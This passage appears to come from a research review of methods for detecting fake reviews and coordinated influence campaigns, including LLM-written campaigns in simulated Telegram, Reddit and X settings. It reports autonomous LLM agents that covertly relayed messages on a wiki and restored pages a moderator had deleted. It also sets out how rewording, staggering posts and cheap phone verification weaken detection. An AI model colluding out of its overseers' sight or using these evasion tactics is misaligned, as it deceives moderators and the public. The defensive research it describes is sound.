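Newly launched products have few reviews, and therefore few links, yet Ge and colleagues found that they are attractive targets. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks*, designed a detector called DS-DGA-GCN with them in mind. It begins with two measures of the network around each account or product. One is the diversity of its neighbours, calculated as an entropy:

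H = −Σ p_k log p_k

Here p_k is the share of neighbours of type k. A product reviewed only by one-time accounts scores 0, while one with an even split of one-time and regular reviewers scores 0.69. The full version also gives more weight to well-connected neighbours. The other measure, self-similarity, is how much the same pattern of links repeats at different scales. The researchers treat self-similarity as a sign of collusion.

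A linear classifier combines the two into a suspicion score from 0 to 1. On Amazon, fake reviewers averaged 0.85 and real ones 0.55. An attention step then gives more weight to suspicious neighbours. It also uses the time between events and the accounts' positions in the wider network. The score's direct effect is fairly small. Other things being equal, a neighbour at 0.85 gets at most 16% more weight than one at 0.55.

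The paper's headline accuracy of 89.8% on Amazon is the same as its accuracy for products with more than 200 reviews. For products with fewer than 50, accuracy was 74.5% and the AUC fell from 0.945 to 0.835. DS-DGA-GCN had the highest AUC in every size group on Amazon, but a plain graph convolutional network had a slightly higher F1 in all three (0.730 against 0.724 for products with the fewest reviews). DS-DGA-GCN's added components therefore improved the ranking of accounts more than the final decisions.

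Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the detector transfers to another site, which few studies do. After training on Amazon, it had an AUC of 0.858 on Yelp without Yelp labels, and 0.898 after further training on 5% of them. On Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform, the AUC was 0.760 without text and 0.792 with multilingual embeddings. Link patterns seem to carry over reasonably well between similar sites.

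All these figures should be treated with caution because the paper doesn't explain who decided which reviewers were fake. It also excluded accounts with fewer than three reviews and didn't test AI-written text. Like ElsieDet's scores, the two network measures don't depend on wording, but they would change if an organiser spread the reviews over more accounts.

### Recognising AI writing from the words alone

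Text is one of the main inputs to both FraudSquad and TH-GNN, so their usefulness depends partly on whether AI-written reviews remain recognisable. Meng and colleagues found that neither people nor general-purpose language models could recognise them. People were too suspicious of positive reviews and too ready to believe fake negative ones, while the language models tended to classify most reviews as real.

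Classifiers trained for the task do much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on texts that included 200 Amazon reviews and 100 restaurant reviews, all written before 2020. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a matching version of every review. The ranges cover the four models:

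| Detector | Human reviews flagged, Amazon | Human reviews flagged, restaurants | AI reviews missed, Amazon | AI reviews missed, restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0–0.5% | 0–2% |
| Originality.ai | 1.7% | 2.2% | 0–1.6% | 0–4.5% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 1.0% | 0.5–5% | 2–7% |
| RoBERTa (open-source) | 31% | 52% | 25.5–51% | 17–33% |

These results are strong for such short texts, with the Amazon reviews averaging about 80 words. But Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's threshold on the same texts they used to score it, and set a separate threshold for each genre. On a scale from 0 to 1, Pangram's threshold was 0.0021 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A review site can't tune a detector this way unless it already knows which reviews are AI-written. Jabarian and Imas also tried "humanizer" software, which rewrites AI text to make it look human. Pangram still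 caught most of the rewritten text, but the other detectors became less reliable.

Research detectors can do far worse than the commercial ones. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) tested detectors on 32,000 texts, a quarter of them Yelp reviews or machine-written equivalents. The best detector, DetectGPT, had an overall AUC of only 0.742, and the detectors' ranking varied substantially with the kind of text.

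### Unfamiliar writers

Developers trained the open-source RoBERTa detector on text from GPT-2, a much older model, and it failed on text from the models of 2025. Agrahari and colleagues propose a detector that learns to recognise each new model from a few labelled examples. This would make updates easier, but somebody would still have to obtain those examples.

Commercial detectors have kept up better. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 500-word passages by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The detectors missed at most 1% of passages when the models wrote from a simple request, but 10% to 18% when the models imitated a particular author's style. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human-written passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%.

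Epoch AI's test didn't include reviews. Blog posts are probably the closest of its three genres, and the detectors missed 4%, 6% and 19% of the AI-written blog posts that imitated a person's style. Reviews are much shorter, so a detector has less evidence, but a model also has less text in which to imitate someone convincingly. The result is most relevant to elite sybils, because their accounts already have a recognisable style that a model could imitate.

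Some weaknesses of AI-written reviews may also disappear as models improve. Lerman and colleagues cite studies in which such reviews were more readable than human ones but less specific and less emotional, with a more mechanical structure. Liu and Poesio (2025), in *Exploring the Usage of Knowledge Graphs*, note that smaller models' fakes are easier to recognise because the models contain little information about the subject. They gave a Llama model extra facts to produce more realistic fakes for training a detector. The detector's accuracy improved by only 0.24 or 1.28 percentage points, depending on how they used the facts.

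### Honest reviewers who use AI

Even a perfect detector of AI writing wouldn't identify fake reviews, because honest customers may use a language model to correct grammar, translate a draft or turn a few notes into paragraphs. It would also miss paid reviewers who write every word themselves, as many of those recruited on Facebook presumably did.

Suppose the restaurant's 40 bought reviews are all AI-written, and 20% of its 160 genuine reviewers also used AI. A perfect AI detector would flag 72 reviews, 32 of them genuine. On a site where 5% of reviews are fake, under the same assumptions, only 21% of the flagged reviews would be fake.

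Distinguishing AI-generated reviews from human drafts polished by AI would help, but this is difficult when the detector wasn't trained on text from the model used. *PeerReveal* (2026) attempts it with academic peer reviews. On one outside test set, where the AI text came from models absent from the training data, its detector correctly labelled only 48% of fully AI-generated reviews and labelled half as human reviews rewritten by AI. It also labelled about 14% of purely human reviews as either AI-generated or AI-rewritten. Consumer reviews are shorter than peer reviews and may be even harder to classify.

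Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first decide how many false accusations it will accept, then set the detector's threshold to stay within that limit. Pangram was the only detector they tested that could catch nearly all AI text while wrongly flagging no more than 0.5% of human-written text. At that rate, a site with a million human-written reviews would still label up to 5,000 of them as AI-written. The limit covers only human-written text, so it excludes honest reviews that AI helped to write.

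AI writing is more useful as evidence when a site counts it across all of a product's reviews. At the busy shop, 280 reviews arrive during the 60 days of a dispersed campaign, including the 40 bought ones. If 20% of honest reviewers use AI, an honest shop would have about 56 AI-written reviews among 280, with a standard deviation of 6.7. This shop would have 88, an excess of 4.8 standard deviations. The excess in the number of reviews alone is 2.6 standard deviations. Spreading out the posts doesn't reduce the excess of AI-written reviews, as long as the site examines the whole period.

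The calculation requires knowing what share of honest reviewers use AI. A restaurant popular with tourists might have many customers who need help writing in English. If 30% of its honest reviewers used AI, about 84 of its 280 reviews would be AI-written even if it had bought none.

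## Detecting campaigns that reword and stagger their posts

FraudSquad and TH-GNN were both tested on AI-written reviews, but neither test varied the time between a campaign's posts. The closest experiments come from research on political posts. A political campaign resembles a set of bought reviews in that one organiser directs many accounts at a shared target, but the target is a claim or a candidate instead of a restaurant, and each account usually posts about it many times.

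### Linking accounts by what they share

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general method for Twitter that includes SynchroTrap as a special case. An investigator first guesses what a campaign's accounts would have in common, such as images, reposts or posting times. The method links each account to the items it used, which gives a graph much like a review graph. It then links accounts that share items, with stronger links for more shared items, and drops the weak links. Each connected set of accounts that remains is a possible campaign. The method does not use friendships between accounts, and *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) explains that friendships may not reveal covert campaigns.

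A common measure of link strength is cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ is the weight of item i for account a, or 0 if the account didn't use it. Popular items usually get a lower weight, because sharing a celebrity's post is weak evidence of coordination. If two accounts each reposted 20 messages, with five in common, and all messages have equal weight, their similarity is 5/20, or 0.25.

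In one of the paper's five case studies, Pacheco and colleagues reasoned that a campaign could use a language model to paraphrase every tweet but would still need the same hashtags to reach its audience. They looked for accounts that had used an identical sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day, and found 1,809 around the 2018 US midterm elections. On a review site, the product is the equivalent of the hashtags, since a campaign can't change it without losing its purpose.

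The largest group on one day had 404 accounts, all of which tweeted through an app that called for stricter gun laws. Their posts were coordinated, but the people behind them may have been sincere supporters who let the app post for them. Pacheco and colleagues stress that their method finds coordination, whether or not anyone is being deceived. In two of the three case studies where they could check, most of the coordinated accounts behaved like humans rather than automated programs.

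Three of the case studies kept only the most similar 0.5% or 1% of links between accounts. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) keeps only the top 0.001%, separately for reposts, hashtags, URLs, words and images. With 49,333 accounts, that leaves at most about 12,000 links for each kind of behaviour. The researchers then inspected the resulting groups by hand. A percentage cut-off is a sensible way to choose what to inspect, but it cannot show that a campaign exists, because some pairs would be the most similar even if all the accounts had acted independently.

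### Modelling honest overlap

To decide whether an overlap is suspicious, a detector needs a null model, which predicts how much overlap honest accounts would have by chance. Pacheco and colleagues left this for future work, but suggested repeatedly shuffling which accounts used which items. The p-value of a link between two accounts would be the share of shuffles that produce a similarity at least as high as the real one.

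Suppose the two accounts with a similarity of 0.25 had each picked their 20 messages at random from 1,000. They would share 0.4 messages on average, and the probability of sharing five or more would be about 1 in 40,000. Now suppose ten of the 1,000 messages went viral, and every account had a 50% chance of reposting each of them. Two independent accounts would then have about an 8% chance of sharing at least five of the viral messages. A similarity of 0.25 is therefore good evidence of coordination in the first case but not in the second.

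*A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) makes this kind of correction. It compares each pair's overlap with the overlap expected from their activity and the items' popularity, and can combine evidence from several kinds of behaviour. The paper acknowledges two weaknesses. A large campaign can make its own overlap look normal because it adds to the items' popularity figures. The model also doesn't account for topics, communities or timing, so it would still treat the novelist's 300 readers as suspicious, although they choose the same books because they share a taste.

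The threshold for linking a pair of accounts also has to become stricter as a site grows, because more pairs will pass it by chance. A site with 1,000 accounts has 499,500 pairs, so a threshold of p < 0.001 would produce about 500 chance links, an average of one per account. Doubling the threshold to 0.002 would raise the average to two. If those links fell at random, they would join about 800 of the 1,000 accounts into one connected group, even with no coordination.

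Testing accounts as a group requires less evidence about each pair. Forty campaign accounts form 780 pairs. If only one in five of those pairs passes the 0.001 threshold, the group has 156 links, whereas 40 randomly chosen honest accounts would average about 0.8. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) builds on this idea by turning each pair's p-value into a score. A campaign of k accounts among n then appears as a k × k block of high scores in an n × n table, and the paper derives limits on when such a block is detectable at all.

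The paper objects to clustering without a statistical model, because such clustering always divides a network into groups, even if the network contains no campaign. The Louvain method, which ElsieDet used on Dianping, does this. When the researchers applied four null models to 26 real information operations, the strength of the signal depended heavily on the model, since each attributes different parts of the accounts' synchrony to chance. They also cite a finding that evidence of coordination between different states' operations disappeared once the analysis included ordinary accounts for comparison.

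### How a test can produce false evidence

*Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) describes how such a test went wrong. The data came from a German-language programming wiki that, Fortune (2026) reported, OpenAI's agents had used as a private message board. The test was meant to show whether different agents edited the same page within 24 hours of each other more often than chance would predict. It listed pairs of nearby edits, counted those made by two different agents, and compared that count with the counts from 2,000 random reassignments of the agents' names.

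The first result's p-value of 0.0005 came from how the code filtered the data and was not evidence of collusion. The code had discarded every pair by a single agent before the test began, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs counted as coordinated. Reassigning the names could only reduce that number, so the test produced the smallest p-value possible with 2,000 reassignments.

In the corrected analysis, 24,052 of 27,162 pairs (88.6%) involved different agents, significantly fewer than expected by chance. Agents tended to make several edits in a row to the same page. The random reassignment broke up these sessions, so the chance baseline did not reflect this habit.

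Yet the agents clearly had cooperated. Murtuza found that 4,320 of 13,692 edits contained the language of messages passed between agents, and that 53 agents had restored pages deleted by the wiki's moderator. The statistical test had little chance of detecting this because, with 606 agents in the analysis, almost every pair in the shuffled data already involves two different agents, so cooperation can hardly raise the share of such pairs. Using too crude a null model can therefore lead a test to miss real coordination, as well as to find coordination that isn't there.

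Several of Murtuza's other mistakes could easily occur on a review site:

- **Busy pages.** Including eight general pages, among them the wiki's front page, multiplied the number of pairs by 20. A famous restaurant that every tourist reviews would have the same effect. Murtuza excluded these pages only from the pair test, because agents had repeatedly vandalised the front page and it was important evidence elsewhere.
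- **Early filtering.** Dropping agents with few edits at the start made some pages' histories disappear, along with evidence of agents who appeared once to restore a deleted page. A review detector that begins by dropping occasional reviewers loses the throwaway accounts.
- **Guessed vocabulary.** A list of words such as "message" and "reply" matched only 33 edits. Murtuza found the other 4,287 by reading samples and adding words the agents actually used, such as "relay" and "cohort".
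- **Mismatched names.** Two files wrote page names differently, so none of 5,217 deletions matched a page's history. After the fix, 3,969 did.

### Planting campaigns in real Telegram data

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) directly tested how rewording and staggering posts affect a detector. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on Telegram, where channels broadcast to subscribers. The messages were posted between March and August 2025, and the channels covered the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Iran and Israel. The researchers then added invented campaigns to their copy of the data, so they knew which channels belonged to one.

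Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote their posts in the style of real channels. Every day, each one published ten ordinary posts about the news and, in most campaigns, four posts that pushed a fictional claim. The claims concerned either invented organisations with distinctive names or vague rumours, such as the opening of a new humanitarian corridor. The researchers tried 20 combinations of wording, timing, size and other features, generated each one three times, and ran five detectors over a two-week period:

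| Detector | What counts as a match between two channels |
|---|---|
| Identical text | The same text within an hour |
| Shared link | The same web address within an hour |
| Synchrony | Posts in the same two-minute slots, more often than the channels' activity predicts |
| Wording | Highly similar words and word pairs within six hours |
| Meaning | Highly similar multilingual text embeddings within six hours |

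The strength of the tie between channels i and j is

w = c / √(nᵢ nⱼ)

where c is the number of matches and nᵢ and nⱼ are the channels' numbers of original posts. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties. The division is necessary because large news channels that cover the same events inevitably publish many similar posts. Without it, they ranked above the campaigns.

The table gives the AUC for some of the campaigns with ten channels. The last column gives the share of the meaning detector's ten highest-scoring channels that belonged to the campaign.

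| Campaign | Identical text | Synchrony | Wording | Meaning | Top ten correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, within five minutes | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Copied, over six hours | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Reworded, within five minutes | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Reworded, over six hours | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 100% |
| English and Russian, over six hours | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 100% |
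| Reworded vague rumours, over six hours | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 100% |
| The same, one campaign post a day | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 10% |
| Vague rumours in each channel's own style, one a day | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 3% |

Identical-text detection had a perfect AUC against copied posts, but only 0.36 to 0.53 against campaigns that reworded them. Its AUC was often below 0.5, probably because real channels sometimes repeat one another exactly, while reworded campaign posts rarely do. Synchrony detection had an AUC of 0.95 to 0.97 when a campaign posted within five minutes and 0.42 to 0.54 when it spread the posts over six hours. Shared-link detection had a perfect AUC, but only when the campaign used a shared link.

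Similarity of wording held up better, but its accuracy depended on the size of the campaign. For reworded posts spread over six hours, its AUC was 0.63 with five channels and 0.95 with 20. Similarity of meaning detected every campaign that posted four times a day, whatever its size, language or timing. In the hardest of these cases, during the first two weeks of the Iran–Israel war, 87% of the ten top-ranked channels belonged to the campaign.

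### Why quiet campaigns disappear

With one campaign post a day instead of four, the meaning detector's AUC was still 0.94 or 0.87, depending on the style of the posts, but an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would find at most one campaign channel. At an AUC of 0.94, a campaign channel ranks above 94% of real channels on average. With 195 real channels, about 12 would still rank above it, enough to fill the top ten.

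A campaign channel's score falls as campaign posts become a smaller share of its output. If each campaign post matches one post from every other campaign channel, and ordinary posts match nothing, a channel with four campaign posts among 14 a day has ties of 4/14 and a score of 1.43. With one campaign post among 11, the ties are 1/11 and the score is 0.45. In a week without any campaign, the median score among the 100 real channels that Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured was 0.14, and a tenth of them scored above 0.44. A score of 1.43 is well above the scores of these channels, but 0.45 is similar to those of the highest-scoring tenth.

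Accounts in review campaigns usually post even less. Even at one post a day, each Telegram channel promoted the campaign's claims 14 times in two weeks, but each of the restaurant's 40 bought reviews may come from a different account that never mentions the restaurant again. Honest reviews of one restaurant also resemble each other in meaning, because customers describe the same food and service. Matching by meaning is therefore likely to work better on accounts that an agent reuses for many clients than on a single order of reviews.

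The results for louder campaigns may also be somewhat inflated. The same language model wrote all the campaign channels' ordinary posts, mostly from the same day's headlines, so these posts may have resembled one another too. That similarity would raise the channels' scores even without the campaign's claims. It was not enough on its own to expose the campaigns that posted once a day, but it may have contributed to their fairly high AUC.

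### Who gets flagged by mistake

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also lowered each detector's threshold until it caught 80% of the campaign channels, then counted the real channels it flagged. The meaning detector flagged at most 0.3% of real channels for every campaign with four posts a day, but 16.6% for the quiet campaign in which each channel kept its own style. That is about 32 real channels for eight campaign channels, a precision of roughly 20%.

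The rate of these mistakes varied widely across political groups. The detector flagged 30% of channels offering alternative views of geopolitics, 29% of those that collect open-source intelligence and 27% of those aligned with Iran. The figure was 16% for pro-Russian channels, 2% for Palestinian and Arab ones, and zero for Israeli ones. Channels that relay the same news agencies or repeat the same official sources were most likely to be wrongly flagged.

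The wording detector flagged different groups. During the war, it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. With so few Israeli channels, the exact percentages are unreliable. But an operator who checked only the overall false-alarm rate would not notice that most false alarms fell on one political community. Review sites could compare false-alarm rates across types of business, neighbourhoods and languages.

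### Staggering for longer than six hours

The longest delay in the experiment was six hours, and the meaning detector looks for matches within six hours. The detector could therefore compare every reworded version of a claim with the others. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a campaign spreads its posts over weeks.

A rough calculation suggests that the effect would be large. If a campaign spread the versions of each claim evenly over a week, only about 7% of pairs would fall within six hours of each other. The score of the campaign with four posts a day would drop from 1.43 to about 0.10, below that of the median real channel. For the restaurant's 40 reviews over 60 days, only six or seven of the 780 pairs would fall within a six-hour limit.

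A few matches can be enough to detect a campaign when honest channels rarely match. A detector with a one-hour limit could still perfectly detect copied posts spread over six hours, although only about 31% of pairs would have fallen within an hour of each other. Honest channels seldom publish identical text, but they often publish similar accounts of the same events. A detector could look for posts with similar meanings over several weeks, but it would find many more matches among honest channels, and nobody has measured whether it could still distinguish a campaign from them.

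The campaign channels had only two weeks of history, while real operations often use aged accounts. The fictional claims are less of a weakness, since the detectors measure similarity, not truth. However, a real campaign would often repeat claims that genuine supporters are already making, which would make its posts harder to distinguish from honest ones. The simulated campaigns also didn't adapt to the detectors.

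### When AI also writes the background

In another experiment, Antonakaki and Ioannidis replaced most of the real channels with simulated ones. The language model wrote the posts for 100 channels, using examples of each real channel's posts and its usual level of activity. Another 20 channels, belonging to governments and state media, replayed their real messages. In a longer run, the simulated channels reacted to the outbreak of war without being told about it, and their daily attention to the conflict followed the real pattern fairly well (a correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.64 for the better of two statistical baselines). But a classifier could easily distinguish their posts from real ones (AUC 0.96).

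Every detector failed in this setting. The meaning detector's AUC was between 0.57 and 0.61, even for a reworded campaign with four posts a day. To catch 80% of the campaign channels, it had to flag 62 to 72 of the 120 other channels. The simulated channels had a median similarity score of 6.1, about 40 times the median of 0.14 for real channels. One model wrote all the simulated channels' posts in response to the same official news, so the channels already looked like one large campaign.

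The campaign channels' cover activity also contributed, averaging 45.5 ordinary posts a day here instead of ten. On the same assumptions as before, this would reduce a campaign channel's score from 1.43 to about 0.40. At best, that score would place it among roughly the most similar fifth of the real channels, so a campaign might hide among them by posting more about other things. SynchroTrap's similarity measure has the same weakness.

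When the researchers let ordinary simulated channels see a reworded campaign's posts, 15 of them restated its claims in their own words within a day. The meaning detector flagged 11 of those 15, compared with about half of the other ordinary channels. A detector that relies on similarity cannot distinguish a campaign's members from the people it has persuaded.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that real platforms may become more uniform as more people write with AI. This is plausible, but a factor of 40 probably exaggerates the effect. Real users work with different models and write about their own experiences, while the simulated channels had no memory beyond six hours of messages and a few sample posts. When a detector fails in a simulated community, the failure may therefore be due more to the simulation than to the detector.

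### Two other simulated campaigns

Simulations can also make detection look too easy. *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) combined the recorded activity of 1,907 human Reddit accounts with that of 1,000 accounts run by GPT-4o mini. The AI accounts spread disinformation in six news forums and also discussed other news. The researchers matched the AI accounts' posting statistics to those of real users and let the model choose which posts to answer.

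The 11 detectors tested classified accounts one at a time instead of looking for groups. One that used only the text had an accuracy of 50.8%, lower than the 65.6% from labeling every account human. The best detector that used account statistics reached 77.5%. A graph neural network that also used the links between accounts reached 89.9%, which suggests that AI accounts can imitate people's writing but not their relationships.

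Qiao and colleagues identify a flaw in their data that undermines this conclusion. They recorded the human activity before they created the AI accounts, so no human replied to an AI account. A graph detector could learn this one-way pattern without learning how real AI accounts behave. When they reversed some of the links at random to imitate human replies, the graph detectors initially became less accurate.

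The account profiles contain an even simpler clue to which accounts are AI. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) reached 97.5% accuracy on the same data, and 99% from profile information alone. A high score on this dataset is therefore poor evidence that a detector can find coordination. *TRACE-Bot* also lists 1,000 human and 1,906 AI accounts, roughly the reverse of the original figures, so its precision and recall may describe the wrong class.

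Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, asked how AI accounts would coordinate if nobody scripted their actions. They simulated a social network of 50 agents, all run by Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were campaigners who promoted a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 were ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign. In one version, the campaigners knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they met every five rounds to agree on a strategy. The researchers ran each version three times, for 50 rounds each time.

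| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Shared strategy | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible links between campaigners present | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | Not given |
| Campaigners' reposts that came from other campaigners | 82% | 96% | 94% | Not given |
| Similarity of meaning between posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity of reposts | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

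Agents that knew who their teammates were coordinated almost as closely as agents that agreed on a strategy. Orlando and colleagues call this coordination emergent and write that the agents received no explicit guidelines for it. But according to their appendix, the instructions for agents that knew their teammates included explicit directions to coordinate, so knowing their teammates may not be the only cause.

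The agents given only their goal are more informative for detection. They had no list of teammates, yet their posts were already far more similar to one another than those of ordinary agents, and they reposted much of the same material. An organiser who gives many AI accounts the same objective may therefore create detectable links without intending to. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2024) provides similar evidence from a real case. Yang and Menczer used simple rules and manual checks to identify 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to post text from ChatGPT. They report that a detector could find these accounts through their coordination patterns, but classifiers of AI-written text could not distinguish them from human accounts.

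The three simulations differ too much for their numbers to be directly comparable:

| | Antonakaki and Ioannidis | Qiao and colleagues | Orlando and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform imitated | Telegram | Reddit | X |
| Campaign accounts | 5 to 20 channels | 1,000 | 10 |
| Background | Up to 195 real channels, or 120 mostly simulated ones | 1,907 recorded human accounts | 40 simulated users |
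| Detection task | Rank campaign channels above others | Classify each account as human or AI | None |

Orlando and colleagues didn't run a detector or instruct their campaigners to avoid one. Their comparison with ordinary agents also makes the campaign look easier to detect, since ten accounts promoting one candidate will naturally write more alike than 40 accounts with opposing political views. It would be fairer to compare the campaigners with genuine supporters of the same candidate who use the same hashtag. A review detector similarly has to distinguish a restaurant's bought reviews from those of customers who enjoyed their meal.

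## Investigating a suspected campaign and choosing a response

When fakes are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more genuine accounts than fake ones. Suppose a review site has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 5,000 are fake. Its detector catches 80% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine accounts. It flags 4,000 fake accounts and 9,950 genuine ones, so 71% of the flagged accounts are genuine.

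A second check can remove most of these mistakes if its errors are independent of the first check's. If the second check catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine accounts, 3,600 fakes and about 500 genuine accounts fail both checks. Precision rises from 29% to 88%, while recall falls from 80% to 72%.

The same calculation works with odds. It starts with the odds that a random account is fake and multiplies them by each check's recall divided by its false-alarm rate:

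(5,000/995,000) × (0.80/0.01) × (0.90/0.05) ≈ 7.2

The odds are about seven to one that an account failing both checks is fake. Failing the first check multiplies the odds by 80, and failing the second multiplies them by 18.

Yang and Menczer ran into the base-rate problem on Twitter in 2023. On a dataset with equal numbers of humans and AI-run bots, a rule based on OpenAI's classifier for AI-written text reached an F1 of 0.84. The same rule flagged 815 of 1,986 random accounts (41%), although they believed such bots were still rare. Only a few of the 250 highest-scoring accounts looked suspicious when they inspected them. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short messages, and even "thank you" scored above the threshold.

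### When two signals count as one

Suppose the first check flags accounts that post several reviews in one day, and the second flags accounts with short gaps between reviews. An honest diner who reviews a month of meals in one evening will fail both, because both measure the same burst of posting. If 60% of the honest accounts that failed the first check also fail the second, 5,970 of them remain flagged and precision is only 38%, because the second check multiplies the odds that a flagged account is fake by 1.5 instead of 18.

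Signals that look different can also have the same cause. If a shop emails its customers on a Friday to ask for reviews and suggest what to mention, it may get honest reviews with similar dates and wording. The email explains both similarities, so an investigator should not count them as separate evidence.

A site can measure how much the two checks' false alarms overlap by running both on accounts it has good reason to consider genuine. It then calculates what share of the accounts flagged by the first check are also flagged by the second. If that share is far above the second check's usual 5%, a flag from the second check adds much less evidence than its error rate suggests.

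### Six steps from alert to decision

An investigation can follow the steps below. The platform can see more than an outside researcher at every one of them.

| Step | What an outside researcher can examine | What only the platform can examine |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start from the target that benefits | Ratings, rivals, ownership of promoted websites | Sales, advertising accounts, payments |
| 2. Widen the time window | Dates of public reviews | Exact times, deleted reviews |
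| 3. Compare with similar targets | Reviews of similar businesses, here and on other sites | Visits and orders at each business |
| 4. Add account records | Profiles, past reviews, public friends | Devices, IP addresses, logins, payment cards |
| 5. Look for an innocent explanation | News coverage, advertised promotions | Coupon use, order records, the account holders' replies |
| 6. Act in proportion | Reporting the pattern to the platform or publishing it | Delaying, downranking, labelling or removing reviews |

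Starting from the targeted business lets investigators group accounts that look ordinary individually. The likely beneficiary of five-star reviews is the business itself, while a run of one-star reviews may benefit a rival.

Someone who benefits from a campaign, or even works for its beneficiary, did not necessarily organise it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) gives an example from politics. While investigating AI-written social media posts, many of which promoted a self-described expert community called the International Burke Institute, OpenAI examined the institute's website and found that 34 of 36 sampled articles were copies of other people's work. Some real people in Israel also seemed to represent the institute, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the Russian operators.

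The second step is to examine reviews from well before and after the alert, since a slow campaign may have begun months earlier. K C and Mukherjee found that fake praise tends to follow honest complaints, which suggests starting before the target's last run of bad reviews. However, an investigator who tries many windows and reports the most striking one will accuse honest businesses. With a threshold of 2.6 standard deviations, an honest business has about a 5% chance of raising an alarm in at least one of ten separate windows. It is safer to choose the windows before looking at the counts, or to confirm the pattern in a period not used to find it.

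Comparing a shop with similar ones can show that an apparent burst of reviews is ordinary. The busy shop's 280 reviews in 60 days were 2.6 standard deviations above the expected 240. If reviews of similar shops nearby rose by 12% over the same period, the expected count rises to about 269, and the excess falls to 0.7 standard deviations. An outside researcher can make this comparison as easily as the platform can, but it is reliable only if the other shops did not buy reviews too.

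Account records come fourth because they are the most intrusive evidence and because almost everyone has some odd detail in their history. An investigator who starts with them can easily find something suspicious about an honest reviewer. By this stage, the investigator should have a specific question, such as whether the accounts that praised the shop during these 60 days have logged in from the same devices.

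The fifth step is to list the innocent explanations and work out what the data would look like if each were true. Forty reviews from one IP address might come from one operator, or from diners using the restaurant's Wi-Fi. The diners would have many different phones and would also log in from other places. If a promotion brought in more customers, orders should have risen with reviews. Suppose the busy shop had 4,800 orders in both the previous 60 days and the current 60, but its reviews rose from 240 to 280. The share of orders that led to a review would have risen from 5% to 5.8%. More customers alone could not explain that increase, but a reminder email could. The investigator should also check whether the alerts fall mainly on one community, as they did on Telegram.

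Outside researchers usually can't identify who controlled the accounts. They can publish the pattern and how unlikely it would be among similar honest targets, but they should be reluctant to name individual reviewers.

### Evidence that costs more to change

A language model can reword a review for almost nothing, and spreading out the posts mainly takes time. Phone numbers, identity documents, old accounts, devices and purchases cost money, so they are better evidence than wording or timing, though some are much cheaper than a site might assume.

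*Identity Amortization* (2026) calculates the cost of phone verification from prices that Thomas and colleagues published for Google accounts. A verification code cost 14 cents and a SIM card 14 to 42 cents. Forty accounts, each with its own code, email address and solved CAPTCHA, would cost $5.83. But 58% of the abusive accounts used phone numbers that had verified at least five accounts. If five accounts share each 14-cent SIM card, the total falls to $1.35. A site that multiplies the price of one verification by the number of accounts would then overestimate the campaign's cost more than fourfold. A limit of one account per number would correct the overestimate, but it would also block families who share a phone.

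Many people can pass phone checks without a number of their own. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) studied disposable phone numbers and found that people mostly used them to get round text-message verification. Messages linked to creating fake accounts had risen from thousands a year in 2018 to millions. Google, Facebook and banks were sending codes to these numbers.

Identity documents and payment cards cost far more. *SoK* (2023), a study of ways to verify people online, lists fake IDs at $200 each and fake credit cards at $25 to $300. Forty fake IDs would cost $8,000, over 30 times what 40 reviews cost at Dianping's top rate. But if an account lasts long enough to post 50 paid reviews, a $200 ID would add only $4 to the cost of each. An organiser who recruits real people avoids this cost because they have their own documents. Requiring documents or cards would also prevent honest customers who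 lack them from posting.

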